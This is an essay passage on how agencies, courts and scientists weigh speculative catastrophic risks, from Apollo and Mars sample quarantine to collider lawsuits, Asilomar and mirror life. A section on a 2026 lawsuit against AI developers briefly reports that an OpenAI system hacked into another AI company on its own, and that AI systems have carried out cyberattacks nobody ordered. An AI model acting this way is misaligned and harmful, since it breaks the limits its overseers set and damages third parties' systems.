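In March 1966 George Mueller, who ran NASA's human spaceflight program, told a House subcommittee that the chance of bringing back deadly material was one in 100 million. In later hearings that year, he said it was one in a billion and attributed that figure to "the best estimate of the biological community". Carter found no reason for the tenfold change.

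Before the landing, NASA officials assured reporters that contamination was extremely unlikely and that the agency was taking every precaution. The first claim fairly summarized scientific opinion, but the second was false. Degroot's archival work shows that officials knew the quarantine would probably not stop a lunar microbe, and the Deccan Herald quotes his finding that the later containment failures were "largely hidden from the public". Jordan Bimm, a historian of science who was not involved in the study, called the quarantine "planetary protection security theatre". One motive was to prevent panic. Michael Crichton's *The Andromeda Strain*, a novel about a deadly germ from space, was a bestseller that summer, and thousands of people had written to NASA about moon germs.

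Degroot concluded that the protocol looked successful only because nobody needed it. The Moon's sterility doesn't answer that criticism, which is about the barriers. Christopher Kraft, NASA's best-known flight director, thought the barriers should never have been there. In his view, "a few scientists crying wolf" had forced NASA to spend millions on a far-fetched danger. The danger to astronauts, in contrast, was familiar. Gus Grissom had nearly drowned in 1961 when his capsule sank, and hoisting an occupied capsule out of rough seas could have killed the crew. On this view, even halfway precautions were more than the risk of contamination justified.

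Mueller's odds allow a rough check on whether the spending was proportionate. With about 3.5 billion people alive, a chance of one in 100 million means at most 35 expected deaths, and one in a billion means at most 3.5. Building and equipping the laboratory cost roughly $135 million in 2020 dollars. A quarantine that worked perfectly would therefore have cost about $4 million for each expected death it prevented on the first figure, and about $40 million on the second. American regulators now commonly value a life at around $10 million, so the laboratory was a bargain or a waste depending on which number Mueller happened to give. (Counting future generations would make it look much better.)

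The quarantine was worth its cost only if it worked. Kraft may have been right that the hazard was remote, but Degroot is right that the containment was bad, so the safety of the Earth depended almost entirely on the Moon being lifeless. NASA could have told Congress this, and Congress could then have asked how good the evidence was that the Moon was lifeless.

### Keeping Mars samples sealed

A robotic mission to Mars doesn't face two of the pressures that led NASA to open Apollo's hatch. It has no crew to keep alive, and no president has promised a landing by the end of the decade. NASA's rules now also make protecting the Earth the highest priority on any mission that returns samples from a place that might have life.

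NASA and the European Space Agency drew up the most developed plan, which covers the rocks collected by the Perseverance rover. *A case-based approach to backward planetary protection compliance* (Clement 2025), a presentation by an engineer at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, describes how it would work. A lander would put the sample tubes into a container while keeping its outside clean, and a small rocket would carry the container into orbit around Mars, where a European spacecraft would pick it up. Engineers call this *breaking the chain of contact*, which means that no surface exposed to Martian dust reaches the Earth unless it is sterile or sealed inside something clean.

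As it approached Earth, the spacecraft would release an entry capsule and then steer away so that any dust on the spacecraft would miss the planet. The capsule would fall into the Utah desert with a heat shield and no parachute. According to a 2023 account in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, technicians would then bag the container, put it in a case, sterilize the case with heat or chemicals, and drive it to a laboratory built to the highest biosafety standard.

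That laboratory would face a conflict that also divided Apollo's scientists. Biologists want the air pressure around the samples lower than outside, so that any leak flows inward. But inward leaks could carry microbes from Earth to the rocks and ruin the search for Martian ones, so geologists and chemists want higher pressure. Some designs try to satisfy both by surrounding a high-pressure space with a low-pressure shell and putting a double-walled isolator full of inert gas between them. The National Research Council warned against this sort of complexity. Many of Apollo's worst problems came from an ambitious vacuum chamber with built-in gloves, and keeping the rocks in a vacuum had no particular benefit.

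An earlier version of the plan relied on ultraviolet light to sterilize dust on the outside of the container. NASA's Office of the Chief Scientist assembled a team to examine the idea, and the team reported in June 2024 in *Independent Scientific Review of Biological Assumptions and Planned Ultraviolet Treatment* (Nagaraja, Domagal-Goldman and colleagues, 2024). Nine of the report's 12 authors came from outside NASA, including three from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The review was therefore independent of the mission but not fully independent of NASA.

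It addressed two questions. The first was how much ultraviolet light is present in the Martian atmosphere, and how far planners may rely on it to kill microbes. The second was whether planners need to worry only about organisms that can reproduce by themselves, or also about viruses, prions (misfolded proteins that cause disease) and loose molecules that carry genetic information. A stronger ultraviolet lamp can't settle the second question, because a dose that kills bacteria may leave a prion intact. A grain of dust can also shield whatever lies beneath it from the light. Keeping the container clean in the first place avoids some of these difficulties.

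### Making a case without a single number

NASA's technical standard allows but does not require missions to keep the chance of release below one in a million in each phase. Clement explains that the Mars team did not think it could apply a probability limit with high certainty to every phase. The team instead proposed an *assurance case*, a structured argument in which each claim is supported by stated reasons and each reason by evidence. The main claim would be that the return is safe enough, supported by the claims that the mission breaks the chain of contact at Mars and that the samples stay contained through landing.

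The evidence would have to meet one of three standards:

- Where analysis alone can give an answer, as with stray dust, the calculated risk should be very low and leave a large margin. Clement's example is a one in 100 million chance of releasing Martian material.
- Where there is a physical container, engineers should show that it survives selected extreme landings, including some with a probability of only about one in a million.
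- Where weight or the environment makes both impossible, the mission should use the best available technology.

This structure is more honest than multiplying guesses to reach a required number, and an outsider can ask for the evidence behind any particular claim. Apollo's certificates stated only that each laboratory was "in a state of readiness". The structure also helps keep containment separate from the question of whether Mars has life, since both supporting claims are about containment.

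The third standard is the weak one because it has no minimum. The best available technology may not be good enough, and NASA's definition lets engineers consider weight limits when they choose it. Engineers could have used the same definition to exclude the 30-pound filter that Apollo left out. The case would also include background information on how hazardous the samples might be, so reviewers might accept a poor seal because they don't expect anything to be alive.

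That temptation remains. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists found NASA officials saying that they were taking all precautions, but that these were probably unnecessary. They may well be right about the biology. Rocco Casagrande, who led the Gryphon study of virus research, told the magazine that the ability to infect an animal like a human is a highly evolved trait, and that escapes from laboratories studying earthly germs are a much more serious risk. This is a reason to think the hazard is small, but it should not make anyone more confident in the container.

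Once the spacecraft leaves Mars orbit, it must deliver the samples on a particular date or at one backup opportunity a day and a half later. Engineers might have only 50 hours between the maneuver that aims it at Earth and the release of the capsule. That is too short for a formal review, so Clement wants regulators to decide before departure, and to agree then on the conditions the spacecraft must meet for the landing to go ahead. If it failed to meet them, the samples would stay in orbit around the Sun. Apollo's committee had no such option, because by the time it pressed its objections about the hatch, acting on them would have delayed the Moon landing.

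### The Genesis crash

An assurance case is only as reliable as the people who check it. In September 2004, NASA's Genesis capsule returned to Earth with particles of the solar wind. As the capsule slowed down in the atmosphere, a plunger in each of several small switches was supposed to compress a spring fully, closing a circuit that would start the release of the parachutes. The designers had put the switches in backwards, so the parachutes never opened, and the capsule hit the Utah desert and broke apart.

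NASA's investigators found that the mistake had passed three checks, as the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists recounts. The design review missed it, and so did the process for verifying that the parts worked. In 2000, after a string of failed missions, NASA had also introduced "red team" reviews to look for errors that others had overlooked, but the red team did not notice that the verification had failed.

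Like the safeguards in Fouchier's laboratory, reviews of the same project are rarely independent, because later reviewers tend to assume that earlier ones did their job. One crash isn't enough to tell how often this happens, but it is a reason to qualify the advice Calogero and others gave for particle colliders, which was to appoint a red team. The red team also has to run its own tests, or at least check that someone has run them.

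Genesis posed no biological danger, since the solar wind carries no microbes. The Mars capsule would avoid the parachute failure that Genesis suffered by landing without a parachute. Its container would have to survive a hard landing every time, but engineers can at least test this on Earth, and a prototype did well in a drop test in March 2022.

### Plans in late 2026

No one has yet brought a sample back from Mars. In January 2026 Congress declined to fund NASA's existing program to retrieve the Perseverance rover's sample tubes. NASA has since renewed its effort, but a cheaper or faster mission would not necessarily keep every safeguard in the earlier design. China's Tianwen-3 may return samples first, and a race could recreate the deadline pressure of Apollo.

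China plans to receive its Mars samples at a laboratory in Hefei, a city of about 10 million people. In 1965 the US Public Health Service wanted lunar samples to go first to an isolated station outside the country, and NASA had to persuade it to accept Houston. A remote site would not stop an organism that spreads easily, though it might provide some of the delay that participants in the 1964 conference hoped for.

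Other proposals would keep the samples off the Earth. Barry DiGregorio, who founded a group opposed to bringing Martian samples directly to Earth, favors examining them on a space station or a lunar base. Gizmodo's *Biologists Want NASA to Build a Quarantine Lab for Alien Germs* reports on a campaign by an expert on invasive species and a former Pentagon strategist to build a containment laboratory on the Moon. Distance would be a better barrier than any glove box, but the research would suffer, since a good electron microscope for finding viruses can be 20 feet tall and cost $20 million. And if people worked in the laboratory, someone would again have to decide when to let them come home.

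## Too speculative to count: courts, regulators and review panels

Institutions sometimes decline to discuss a danger because they consider it too speculative. They argue that nobody has to weigh a scenario that lacks credible evidence, and that this scenario lacks it. If both premises are true, the institution can leave the scenario out of its decision without estimating a probability or choosing a threshold.

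The second premise is hard to assess because people use "speculative" in at least three ways. A scenario may be merely logically possible, like a dragon flying out of a particle collider. It may follow from a serious but unconfirmed theory, like the production of black holes at the LHC. Or it may have evidence behind it but no reliable probability. Laboratory workers do catch the germs they study, but nobody knows how often this will start a pandemic. The argument works against the first kind of scenario, but institutions also use it against the other two.

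In July 1999 *Scientific American* printed a letter from Walter Wagner, a reader who worried that RHIC might make black holes. The physicist Frank Wilczek replied that it could not, but added that it might make strangelets, which he called a "speculative but quite respectable possibility". He did not think they would be dangerous. According to *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk*, this remark set off the press inquiries about strangelets. Wilczek meant that physicists took the theory seriously but had not confirmed it, which is a reason to investigate a danger.

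### Matching one fear with another

The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson uses the term *mere possibility argument* for an argument that relies only on something being possible. Anyone can counter such an argument by pointing to the opposite possibility. For example, a collider that might destroy humanity might also save it in some way that nobody can describe. Stephen Hawking said something close to this when he called the LHC "vital if the human race is not to stultify and eventually die out". Hansson suggests checking whether an action could just as easily have the opposite effect, and whether the alternative could just as easily cause the same harm.

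Critics of the Large Hadron Collider described a mechanism by which running it could destroy the Earth. Merely suggesting that leaving it switched off could be just as disastrous does not answer them, because a supporter would need a comparably detailed account of how that could happen.

Even when possible harms and benefits are vague, they don't always cancel out. An unknown chemical is more likely to harm a healthy person than to improve their health, because a working body can go wrong in many more ways than it can get better. So novelty can be some evidence of danger in a system people depend on, but it is weak evidence because it counts against every new drug and machine.

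Some physicists compared the risk from black holes to absurd events that quantum mechanics technically allows. Nima Arkani-Hamed told the *New York Times* that there was a minuscule probability that the LHC "might make dragons that might eat us up". Jos Engelen, CERN's chief scientific officer, said that quantum mechanics gives a pen a tiny chance of falling through a table, yet nobody has ever seen it happen. He also said that CERN told its officials to describe the probability of disaster as zero rather than very small. Johnson calls the comparison with such events a straw man, because no critic had relied on the quantum chance that anything could happen. By the same reasoning, one could dismiss the evidence that smoking causes cancer because there is also a quantum chance that a cigarette will turn into dynamite.

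### How American environmental law treats remote harms

The National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 requires US agencies to publish an environmental impact statement before any major action that may significantly affect the environment. Courts soon held that a statement could leave out "remote and highly speculative" consequences, because no statement could list everything conceivable. These rulings did not settle what an agency should do about a possible catastrophe when it lacked important information.

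In 1978 the White House Council on Environmental Quality, which wrote the rules for environmental impact statements, adopted a strict one for missing information. If the information was impossible or far too expensive to get and an agency wanted to go ahead anyway, it had to include a "worst case analysis" and indicate how likely the worst case was. Under this rule, a federal appeals court in 1983 required the Army Corps of Engineers to analyze what would happen if a supertanker lost its entire cargo of oil in Galveston Bay, Texas.

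The council dropped the requirement in 1986 because it thought the rule led to endless speculation, since a challenger could always imagine something worse than the case an agency had analyzed. The new rule required agencies to say what information was missing and to evaluate "reasonably foreseeable" harms. These explicitly included low-probability catastrophes, provided that the analysis was supported by credible scientific evidence, was not "pure conjecture", and stayed within reason. The Supreme Court upheld the change in 1989, in a case about a proposed ski resort. It accepted that the old rule could distort decisions by overemphasizing highly speculative harms.

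The 1986 wording seems about right, because it excludes imaginary harms without requiring that anyone has seen the harm or can calculate its probability. Agencies and their critics could still disagree about what was credible. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission refused to consider a terrorist attack when it reviewed a storage facility for used fuel at the Diablo Canyon power plant in California, partly because nobody could quantify the risk. A federal appeals court rejected that reasoning in 2006. It pointed out that the commission was already working to protect nuclear plants from terrorists, which is hard to reconcile with calling an attack too speculative to study.

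Phillips-Robins notes that the Supreme Court has also sometimes been more lenient, letting agencies treat small, uncertain risks of disaster as zero. In 1983, for instance, it allowed the same commission to license reactors on the assumption that permanent waste storage would leak no radioactive material.

In January 2025 President Trump ordered the council to propose withdrawing its regulations, and the withdrawal took effect that April. The law still covers "reasonably foreseeable" effects, a phrase Congress added in 2023, but no government-wide rule now states that these include improbable catastrophes. Agencies write their own procedures, and the Department of Energy, which owns Brookhaven, has moved most of its procedures into non-binding guidance. In May 2025 the Supreme Court told judges to defer substantially to agencies about what an impact statement must cover. An agency that leaves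 out a remote catastrophe is now less likely to lose in court than under either earlier rule.

Even a thorough impact statement can't stop a project, because the law regulates only the procedure. In 1997 opponents of NASA's Cassini spacecraft sued in Hawaii to prevent its launch. Cassini carried plutonium and was due to swing past the Earth on its way to Saturn. NASA put the chance of an accidental re-entry during that pass below one in a million. Its impact statement implied about 5,000 extra cancer deaths if one happened, while outside critics suggested 200,000 to 40 million. The court found that NASA had considered the risks as the law required, and the court said it could not second-guess the agency's experts.

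NASA's estimate included a 3-in-a-trillion chance that a software error would send Cassini off course. Cassini passed Earth safely in August 1999. Within weeks, NASA lost its Mars Climate Orbiter to the same general kind of error, a mix-up between imperial and metric units. The court had asked only whether NASA had considered the danger, so it had no reason to examine such a number.

### The collider lawsuits

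Wagner tried several times to get a court to consider collider safety. He sued over RHIC in San Francisco in 1999 and in New York in 2000. In San Francisco, the government invoked sovereign immunity, the rule that nobody can sue the United States without its consent. The New York court dismissed his suit because he had already filed a similar one.

In 2008 Wagner and Luis Sancho, who described himself as a researcher in "Time Theory", sued in Hawaii over the LHC without a lawyer. The court had no power over CERN, so they asked it to make the US government prepare an environmental impact statement for its part in the project. Judge Helen Gillmor dismissed the case because American funding and participation were too limited for the environmental law to apply. She wrote that the debate was "of concern to more than just the physicists", but thought it belonged in politics. As Johnson points out,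 a victory would only have paused the American contribution while officials wrote the statement.

A federal appeals court upheld the dismissal in 2010. It held that Wagner lacked standing, the right to bring a case, which requires a credible threat of harm that the court could do something about. The judges called his claim a "speculative fear of future harm". They added that the United States did not control CERN, so the lack of an American impact statement could not cause the harm he feared. That second reason would have been enough on its own, but the court also dismissed a scientific question as speculative without having heard expert testimony on it.

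In the German case, the courts came closer to examining the science. A German citizen living in Zurich first sued CERN in Switzerland, but the court dismissed the case because a treaty gives the laboratory immunity. She then asked the German courts to make her government use its CERN membership to stop the LHC from running at full power. German law already had a standard for remote harms. In a 1978 case about a nuclear reactor at Kalkar, the Federal Constitutional Court held that the state must guard against dangers up to the limit of "practical reason", and that everyone has to live with the uncertainty beyond it.

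In 2010 the same court declined to take up the CERN complaint. It held that, however large the feared harm, the plaintiff had to explain coherently how the experiments would cause it and respond to the scientific arguments against her account. A general distrust of physics was not enough. Otherwise, the court warned, people could stop any research project by issuing suitable warnings. In 2012 an administrative appeals court in Münster rejected what remained of her case, relying on CERN's safety reports of 2003 and 2008.

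A different plaintiff asked the European Court of Human Rights for emergency measures. It refused in a short email that gave no reasons.

None of these courts heard expert witnesses or decided for itself whether the black holes would evaporate. The German courts at least asked for a mechanism, which is a fair way to filter out mere possibilities. But the reports that satisfied the Münster court came from panels that CERN had set up.

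### Judging the review instead of the physics

Johnson argues that courts already have the power to stop an activity because it is too dangerous, but seldom use it. In the 1940s, a Kentucky coal company planned to remove the coal pillars that held up its mine, which lay beneath a hillside with a railroad line. The trial judge refused to stop it because a landslide would kill people only if it happened as a train was passing. A federal appeals court reversed the decision in 1946, writing that a court "will not gamble with human life, at whatever odds", though it acknowledged that a disaster was unlikely.

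Taken literally, that principle would close the railroad as well as the mine. Johnson needed a more selective test, and one that a judge without a physics degree could apply. The proposal is that a court should not try to decide whether black holes evaporate. It should ask how far it can trust the people who say so, by looking at:

- *The theory.* A safety argument deserves less confidence if it relies on new ideas that physicists are still debating.
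- *The work.* Long arguments with many assumptions leave more room for mistakes. The LHC's case against slow-moving black holes relied on eight white dwarf stars, and the data on five of them came from a single 2007 paper. Astronomers had no reason to expect that anyone would use their measurements in a safety case.
- *The culture.* A close-knit group may discourage doubt. When the CERN physicist John Ellis gave a talk on the LHC's safety, he asked the audience to raise their hands if they believed that microscopic black holes would be stable, and joked that he was holding a laser.
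- *The interests.* The court should ask what the reviewers would gain or lose from each answer.

Johnson's *Uncertain Risk, Science Experiments, and the Courts* (2021) adds a fifth item, fraud and faked results. Johnson also suggests comparing what experts say about their own experiments with what they say about other people's. The physicist Lisa Randall considered the risk from the LHC "essentially nonexistent". But when she wrote about the financial crisis, she warned that experts can be shortsighted and have conflicts of interest, and that even unlikely events need attention if they could do enough harm. Randall noticed the tension and admitted she did not quite know how to resolve it.

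These criteria help a court judge how likely a safety argument is to be flawed, but not how likely a catastrophe would be if it were. The formula that Ord and colleagues proposed treats these as separate probabilities. A hasty and self-interested report on the danger of dropping a pencil would do badly on every criterion, even though dropping a pencil is harmless. A court should therefore first ask the plaintiff for a mechanism that could cause the catastrophe, as the German judges did, and then examine the review.

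The German court's worry about obstruction is still serious. Nearly every ambitious experiment involves new theory, a complicated argument and experts who want it to go ahead, so the criteria would count against almost all of them. A delay can stop an experiment as effectively as a ban if funding runs out. Johnson concedes that careless use of injunctions would turn courts into "marionettes" for frivolous objectors. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* would limit review of US government experiments to catastrophic and irreversible dangers in which a small trigger could release much larger forces. That limit alone would exclude few objections, because anyone can allege such a danger.

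Judges have also doubted their own competence. In a 1987 case about radiation injuries from atmospheric nuclear tests, a federal appeals court described judges as "ill-equipped" to evaluate the safety decisions of the officials who ran the tests. But courts, unlike outside scientists, can compel an institution to hand over documents and its staff to testify under oath. They could use this power without taking over the final decision. A judge who found a plausible mechanism and a badly compromised review could order a new review by outsiders, with a deadline. That would delay a sound project by some months, and a frivolous plaintiff would gain little from it.

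### Who wrote the collider reviews

Brookhaven's director appointed the four physicists who reviewed RHIC in 1999: Wit Busza, Robert Jaffe and Wilczek of MIT, and Jack Sandweiss of Yale. None worked for the laboratory, but the judge and legal scholar Richard Posner found that each either planned to take part in the RHIC program or wanted its results for his own theoretical work. Jaffe told a student newspaper that the safety question was absurd. He said the director was in a difficult position because ignoring the question would make the laboratory look careless, but appointing a panel would make people think there was a real problem.

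Dar and two colleagues, all theorists at CERN, wrote the other RHIC study. CERN was planning a similar experiment, so finding a danger at RHIC would have put their own laboratory's plans in doubt too. CERN's 2003 review of the LHC had the most independent panel of these reviews, though one member worked at CERN. Five members of CERN's Theory Division wrote the 2008 review, according to Johnson, although one had his permanent post in Moscow. Steven Giddings, who co-wrote the main calculation, did not work for CERN, but CERN had already approved him for a visiting position. CERN's own scientific advisory committee then checked the review. Its members were senior physicists from several countries who mostly worked elsewhere.

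Johnson compares this to a drug company bringing a medicine to market on the assurance of five of its employees. One reply is that hardly anyone else was qualified. CERN says that half the world's particle physicists come there to do research, and many of the rest know physicists who do. An outsider would have needed years of study to do Giddings and Mangano's calculation.

That is a good reason to have insiders write a safety case, but not to let them alone check it. Calogero and Kent found weaknesses in the RHIC studies without belonging to either team, and Kent's most damaging point needed only elementary probability. As a theoretical physicist at Cambridge, he could follow the technical argument, but he had no stake in the collider. Insiders can also miss simple things. In 2007 one of the LHC's magnet units burst during a test because its designers had overlooked a basic balance of forces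 and nobody had caught the error in four engineering reviews.

In 2010 Ellis told *Physics World* that there was no scientific motivation for the safety reviews and that they were "a foregone conclusion". Johnson takes this to confirm that CERN was looking for a particular result. A more charitable reading is that Ellis thought the evidence from cosmic rays had already settled the matter, and he did say that the community was entitled to see CERN demonstrate it. Even so, a review is less reassuring when the reviewers could not imagine reaching the opposite conclusion, because people who aren't experts have to rely partly on the reviewers' willingness to report bad news.

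### The 2026 lawsuit against AI developers

On November 12, 2026, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in a state court in San Francisco. They are Public Citizen, the Heat Initiative, the Irreplaceable Education Fund and the Alliance for Secure AI. The groups want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models, according to Swenson's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). The complaint relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026). The practices it calls unlawful include developing superintelligence and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better ones.

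Wagner and the other collider plaintiffs could only point to theories, because nobody had ever observed a strangelet or a microscopic black hole. The AI complaint, by contrast, cites documented cyberattacks and other harmful actions by AI systems. In July 2026, as Swenson recounts, an OpenAI system hacked into another AI company on its own.

The defendants have also described the risks differently. CERN told its officials to say that the risk was zero, while the complaint against the AI companies quotes their own warnings that the technology could one day destroy humanity. A court will find it harder to call a danger imaginary when the defendants say it is real. These warnings are not conclusive, since executives may have commercial reasons to make their products sound powerful. But some of the same executives have supported slowing development, which commercial motives explain less well.

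The incidents show that AI systems can carry out cyberattacks, including some that nobody ordered. Human extinction is still an extrapolation from such events, and the plaintiffs would need to explain the steps in between, as the German court required in the CERN case. A judge could accept the evidence about cyberattacks and still find the extinction claim too speculative.

Private companies have neither sovereign immunity nor CERN's treaty protection, but California law requires private plaintiffs in such cases to show that they have lost money or property. The request is far broader than Wagner's, since it would freeze five companies' most advanced work. When Bot Mutiny reported on the case the day after it was filed, no court had ruled on it and no defendant had filed a response.

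## Testing the hazard in stages: recombinant DNA and mirror life

Judges have to rule on the evidence available when a case reaches them, but scientists can sometimes gather more. If nobody knows whether a new kind of experiment is dangerous, researchers can start with a small version under tight restrictions, check whether the feared mechanism works, and then relax or tighten the rules based on what they find. At the outset, the institution has to prove only that the first step is safe enough to take, not that the danger is imaginary.

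Staged testing works only if the small test is informative about the large case and people can survive its failure. A drug trial usually meets both conditions. Twenty volunteers have bodies much like everyone else's, and if one reacts badly, the reaction doesn't spread. The bomb physicists had no small version of a burning atmosphere to test, though they could have measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, as researchers at Oak Ridge later did. The institution must also be as willing to tighten the rules after a bad result as to relax them after a good one.

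### A tumor virus in a gut bacterium

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was preparing to join genes from bacteria to SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumors in hamsters. He planned to put the hybrid DNA into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The microbiologist Robert Pollack heard about the plan from one of Berg's students and telephoned Berg to object. The fear was that the altered bacteria might escape, settle in people's intestines and spread genes that cause cancer. Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, recounts that Berg consulted other scientists and that fall postponed putting the DNA into *E. coli*.

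Researchers already had some evidence about SV40 in people, because batches of polio vaccine had accidentally contained it. In January 1973, at a first, smaller meeting at Asilomar, experts reported no sign of a change in cancer rates among several million recipients. That was reassuring about the virus, but it was little help in judging the risk from a gut bacterium that carried the virus's genes and copied them every time it divided.

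At the same meeting, Francis Black of Yale suggested that five or ten deaths might be a small sacrifice for controlling cancer. James Watson, the co-discoverer of DNA's structure, replied that the dead could easily be people with no connection to the research. Both were thinking of a limited accident, but nobody could promise that an accident with a living, multiplying organism would stay limited.

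Within months, a newly discovered enzyme had made it much easier to join DNA from different species. In July 1974, Berg and his colleagues proposed a moratorium on two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would link DNA from tumor viruses or other animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself inside a cell.

### Containment in proportion to the risk

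About 150 scientists came to the main Asilomar conference in February 1975, 60 of them from outside the United States. They agreed that containment should match the estimated risk as closely as possible, and that it should be strictest at first and change with the estimates. They admitted that the first estimates would be largely intuitive.

The most useful new idea was biological containment, which the British-based biologist Sydney Brenner championed. Sealed rooms and filters can leak, so researchers would also work with weakened bacteria and viruses that should soon die if they escaped. One group of participants stayed up that night and had designed a safer virus on paper by morning.

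Watson had helped to call the moratorium, but at Asilomar he wanted to end it without the detailed restrictions being proposed. Maxine Singer, one of the organizers, asked him what had changed in six months. The evidence had changed very little, because the moratorium had stopped some of the experiments that might have supplied more. Fredrickson points out that the answers would ultimately have to come from the experiments that seemed dangerous. The conference added a way to do some of them under restriction. On the last morning, an overwhelming majority supported Brenner's wording: "Work should proceed, but with appropriate safeguards; the pause is over."

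### What the mouse experiments tested

Malcolm Martin, who had been at Asilomar, and his National Institutes of Health colleague Wallace Rowe later led a direct test of the fear that had stopped Berg. They used polyoma, a virus that causes tumors in rodents and infects mice very easily. In a maximum-containment laboratory, their team put polyoma DNA into a weakened strain of *E. coli*, then fed the live bacteria to some mice and injected them into others. The bacteria did not infect the mice. Purified DNA containing two copies of the virus's genes joined end to end could cause infections, but it was far less infectious than the virus itself.

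The test was a good one because the mice could easily have become infected. Mice are so susceptible to polyoma that even a weak ability to infect them should have shown up, and an injection is a harsher exposure than a laboratory worker is likely to get. Researchers need to use doses well above any they expect in an accident because animal tests are small. If none of 100 mice becomes infected, the true infection rate could still be as high as 3 percent.

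The test was also narrow, using only one virus in one weakened strain. It checked for infection, not for cancers that might take decades to appear. It did not cover the other half of the moratorium, the experiments with toxins and antibiotic resistance.

The US first substantially loosened its rules at the end of 1978, before the team published its results in early 1979. Much of the case for loosening came from a 1977 meeting in Falmouth, Massachusetts, where scientists concluded that the standard laboratory strain, K-12, would not become a dangerous gut germ. According to Fredrickson, one of Asilomar's working groups had already made similar calculations, but the debate moved too fast for anyone to absorb them. Reasoning about K-12 therefore contributed a good deal to the loosening that people now tend to credit to testing.

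Berg judged in 2007 that the group had overestimated the risks, as the committee seems to have suspected all along. AI Impacts quotes him as saying in 2015 that the members privately thought the experiments "probably had little or no risk", but that nobody could say the risk was zero. The false positive delayed some laboratories by several years and required expensive new facilities. Because the scientists had agreed in advance that the rules would change with the evidence, they could correct the mistake.

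### Who was missing at Asilomar

Science for the People, an activist group whose signatories included molecular biologists, sent the conference an open letter. The letter said molecular biologists could not regulate the technology wisely by themselves and asked them to continue the moratorium until the public had a say. The participants never formally discussed the letter. Sixteen reporters attended on condition that they publish nothing until the conference ended. In *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* (Ornes, 2026), the historian Luis Campos says the scientists did not get down to writing guidelines until lawyers brought up liability. Years of angry hearings and local disputes followed, although it is hard to know whether inviting more people would have prevented them.

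Critics also object that the organizers left deliberate misuse, including biological weapons, off the agenda. The testing method has the same gap, because showing that a weakened strain is harmless in mice helps predict what happens if someone drops a flask, but not what happens if someone deliberately puts dangerous genes into a vigorous strain. Philippe Kourilsky, a French participant, noticed that ecologists with a global point of view were also missing.

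### Mirror life

Many biological molecules are *chiral*, meaning they can exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand. For each kind of molecule, life on Earth almost always uses the same form. Its DNA is built from right-handed units and its proteins from left-handed ones. A *mirror organism* would be made entirely of the opposite forms. None exists, and evolution could not produce one from ordinary life, because it would have to reverse all the molecules at once.

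In February 2019, about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists met in Virginia to suggest ambitious projects for the US National Science Foundation, and mirror bacteria became a favorite. Mirror molecules resist the body's normal breakdown processes and tend not to provoke immune reactions, so they might work as long-lasting drugs, which mirror bacteria might manufacture. "Everybody—everybody—thought this was cool," John Glass, a specialist in synthetic cells who was there, told Ornes. He recalled that no immunologist or infectious disease expert attended.

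Chemists at Purdue University warned in 1992 that ordinary life would have no defense against an escaped mirror organism, but the possibility seemed too remote to pursue. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, revived the concern around 2019 and described it to the Stanford microbiologist David Relman in 2022. Relman asked leading ecologists and immunologists to find a mistake in the reasoning, and none could. By early 2024 a larger group was treating the danger as a hypothesis and asking specialists to refute it.

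The new reasoning combined several fields. Timothy Hand, an immunologist at the University of Pittsburgh, was at first unconcerned, because mammals can make antibodies against almost any shape. But antibodies come late in an immune response. The cells that first detect a microbe use chiral receptors, and if those receptors don't fit, the later steps may hardly begin. Small numbers of bacteria regularly get through the skin and the gut wall, and the immune system normally clears them. Mirror bacteria that got through might survive and multiply without the special adaptations that ordinary germs need to infect a particular species.

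The same mismatch could protect mirror bacteria outdoors. The viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not infect them, and many microscopic predators might be unable to digest them. Much of the world's food has the wrong handedness for them, which could limit their growth, but some nutrients have no handedness. In *Confronting risks of mirror life*, Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024) judged that many environments, and the insides of animals and plants, contain enough of these nutrients for common kinds of bacteria to grow.

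Their article appeared in *Science* in December 2024 and had 38 authors, including people who had once hoped to create mirror bacteria. They wrote that most of them had started out skeptical. The group said it could not rule out lethal infections across a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans, though it did not predict a catastrophe. They concluded that nobody should make mirror organisms unless someone produces compelling evidence that the organisms are safe.

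### Why not make one and test it?

The Asilomar approach would have been to build a weakened mirror bacterium and study it in containment. Adamala and colleagues considered and rejected this. A strain that depends on a laboratory nutrient might evolve to survive without it, or somebody might make a mistake. More importantly, once a safely disabled version existed, removing its safeguards would be fairly easy, and other people could copy the method. Building even a weakened mirror bacterium would therefore create much of the danger that the later stages were supposed to measure, whereas testing a weakened strain in recombinant DNA research did not give anyone the means to make a new kind of organism.

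Nor would a small test reveal much. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each escaped cell has a one in a million chance of founding a lasting population. A trial with 1,000 cells would almost certainly show nothing, since the chance of even one success is about

1,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 0.1 percent.

A spill of 10 million cells, which would fit in a fraction of a drop, would found 10 populations on average. A sealed tank could hold that many cells, but everyone's safety would depend on the seal, and one tank of soil can't represent every ecosystem on Earth. Adamala and colleagues do not think mirror antibiotics, resistant crops or specially made viruses could stop the organism if it spread, because nobody could deploy them throughout the natural world.

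The benefits of creating mirror organisms are also small enough to give up. Chemists can already make many mirror molecules without them, and Adamala and colleagues want that research to continue.

### The dissenters

Some scientists doubt that the threat deserves this much attention. Ting Zhu, who makes mirror molecules at Westlake University in China, says that mirror organisms are far beyond present-day science and that a broad moratorium on early research would be premature. *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?* (Cara, 2026) quotes one expert who doesn't take the threat seriously at all, because no one has come close to making such an organism. That is a good reason not to panic, but it doesn't address whether the organism would be dangerous. If the obstacles are as great as Zhu believes, almost nothing would be lost by banning the final step. His objection is stronger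 against restrictions on earlier steps that might lead to useful medicines.

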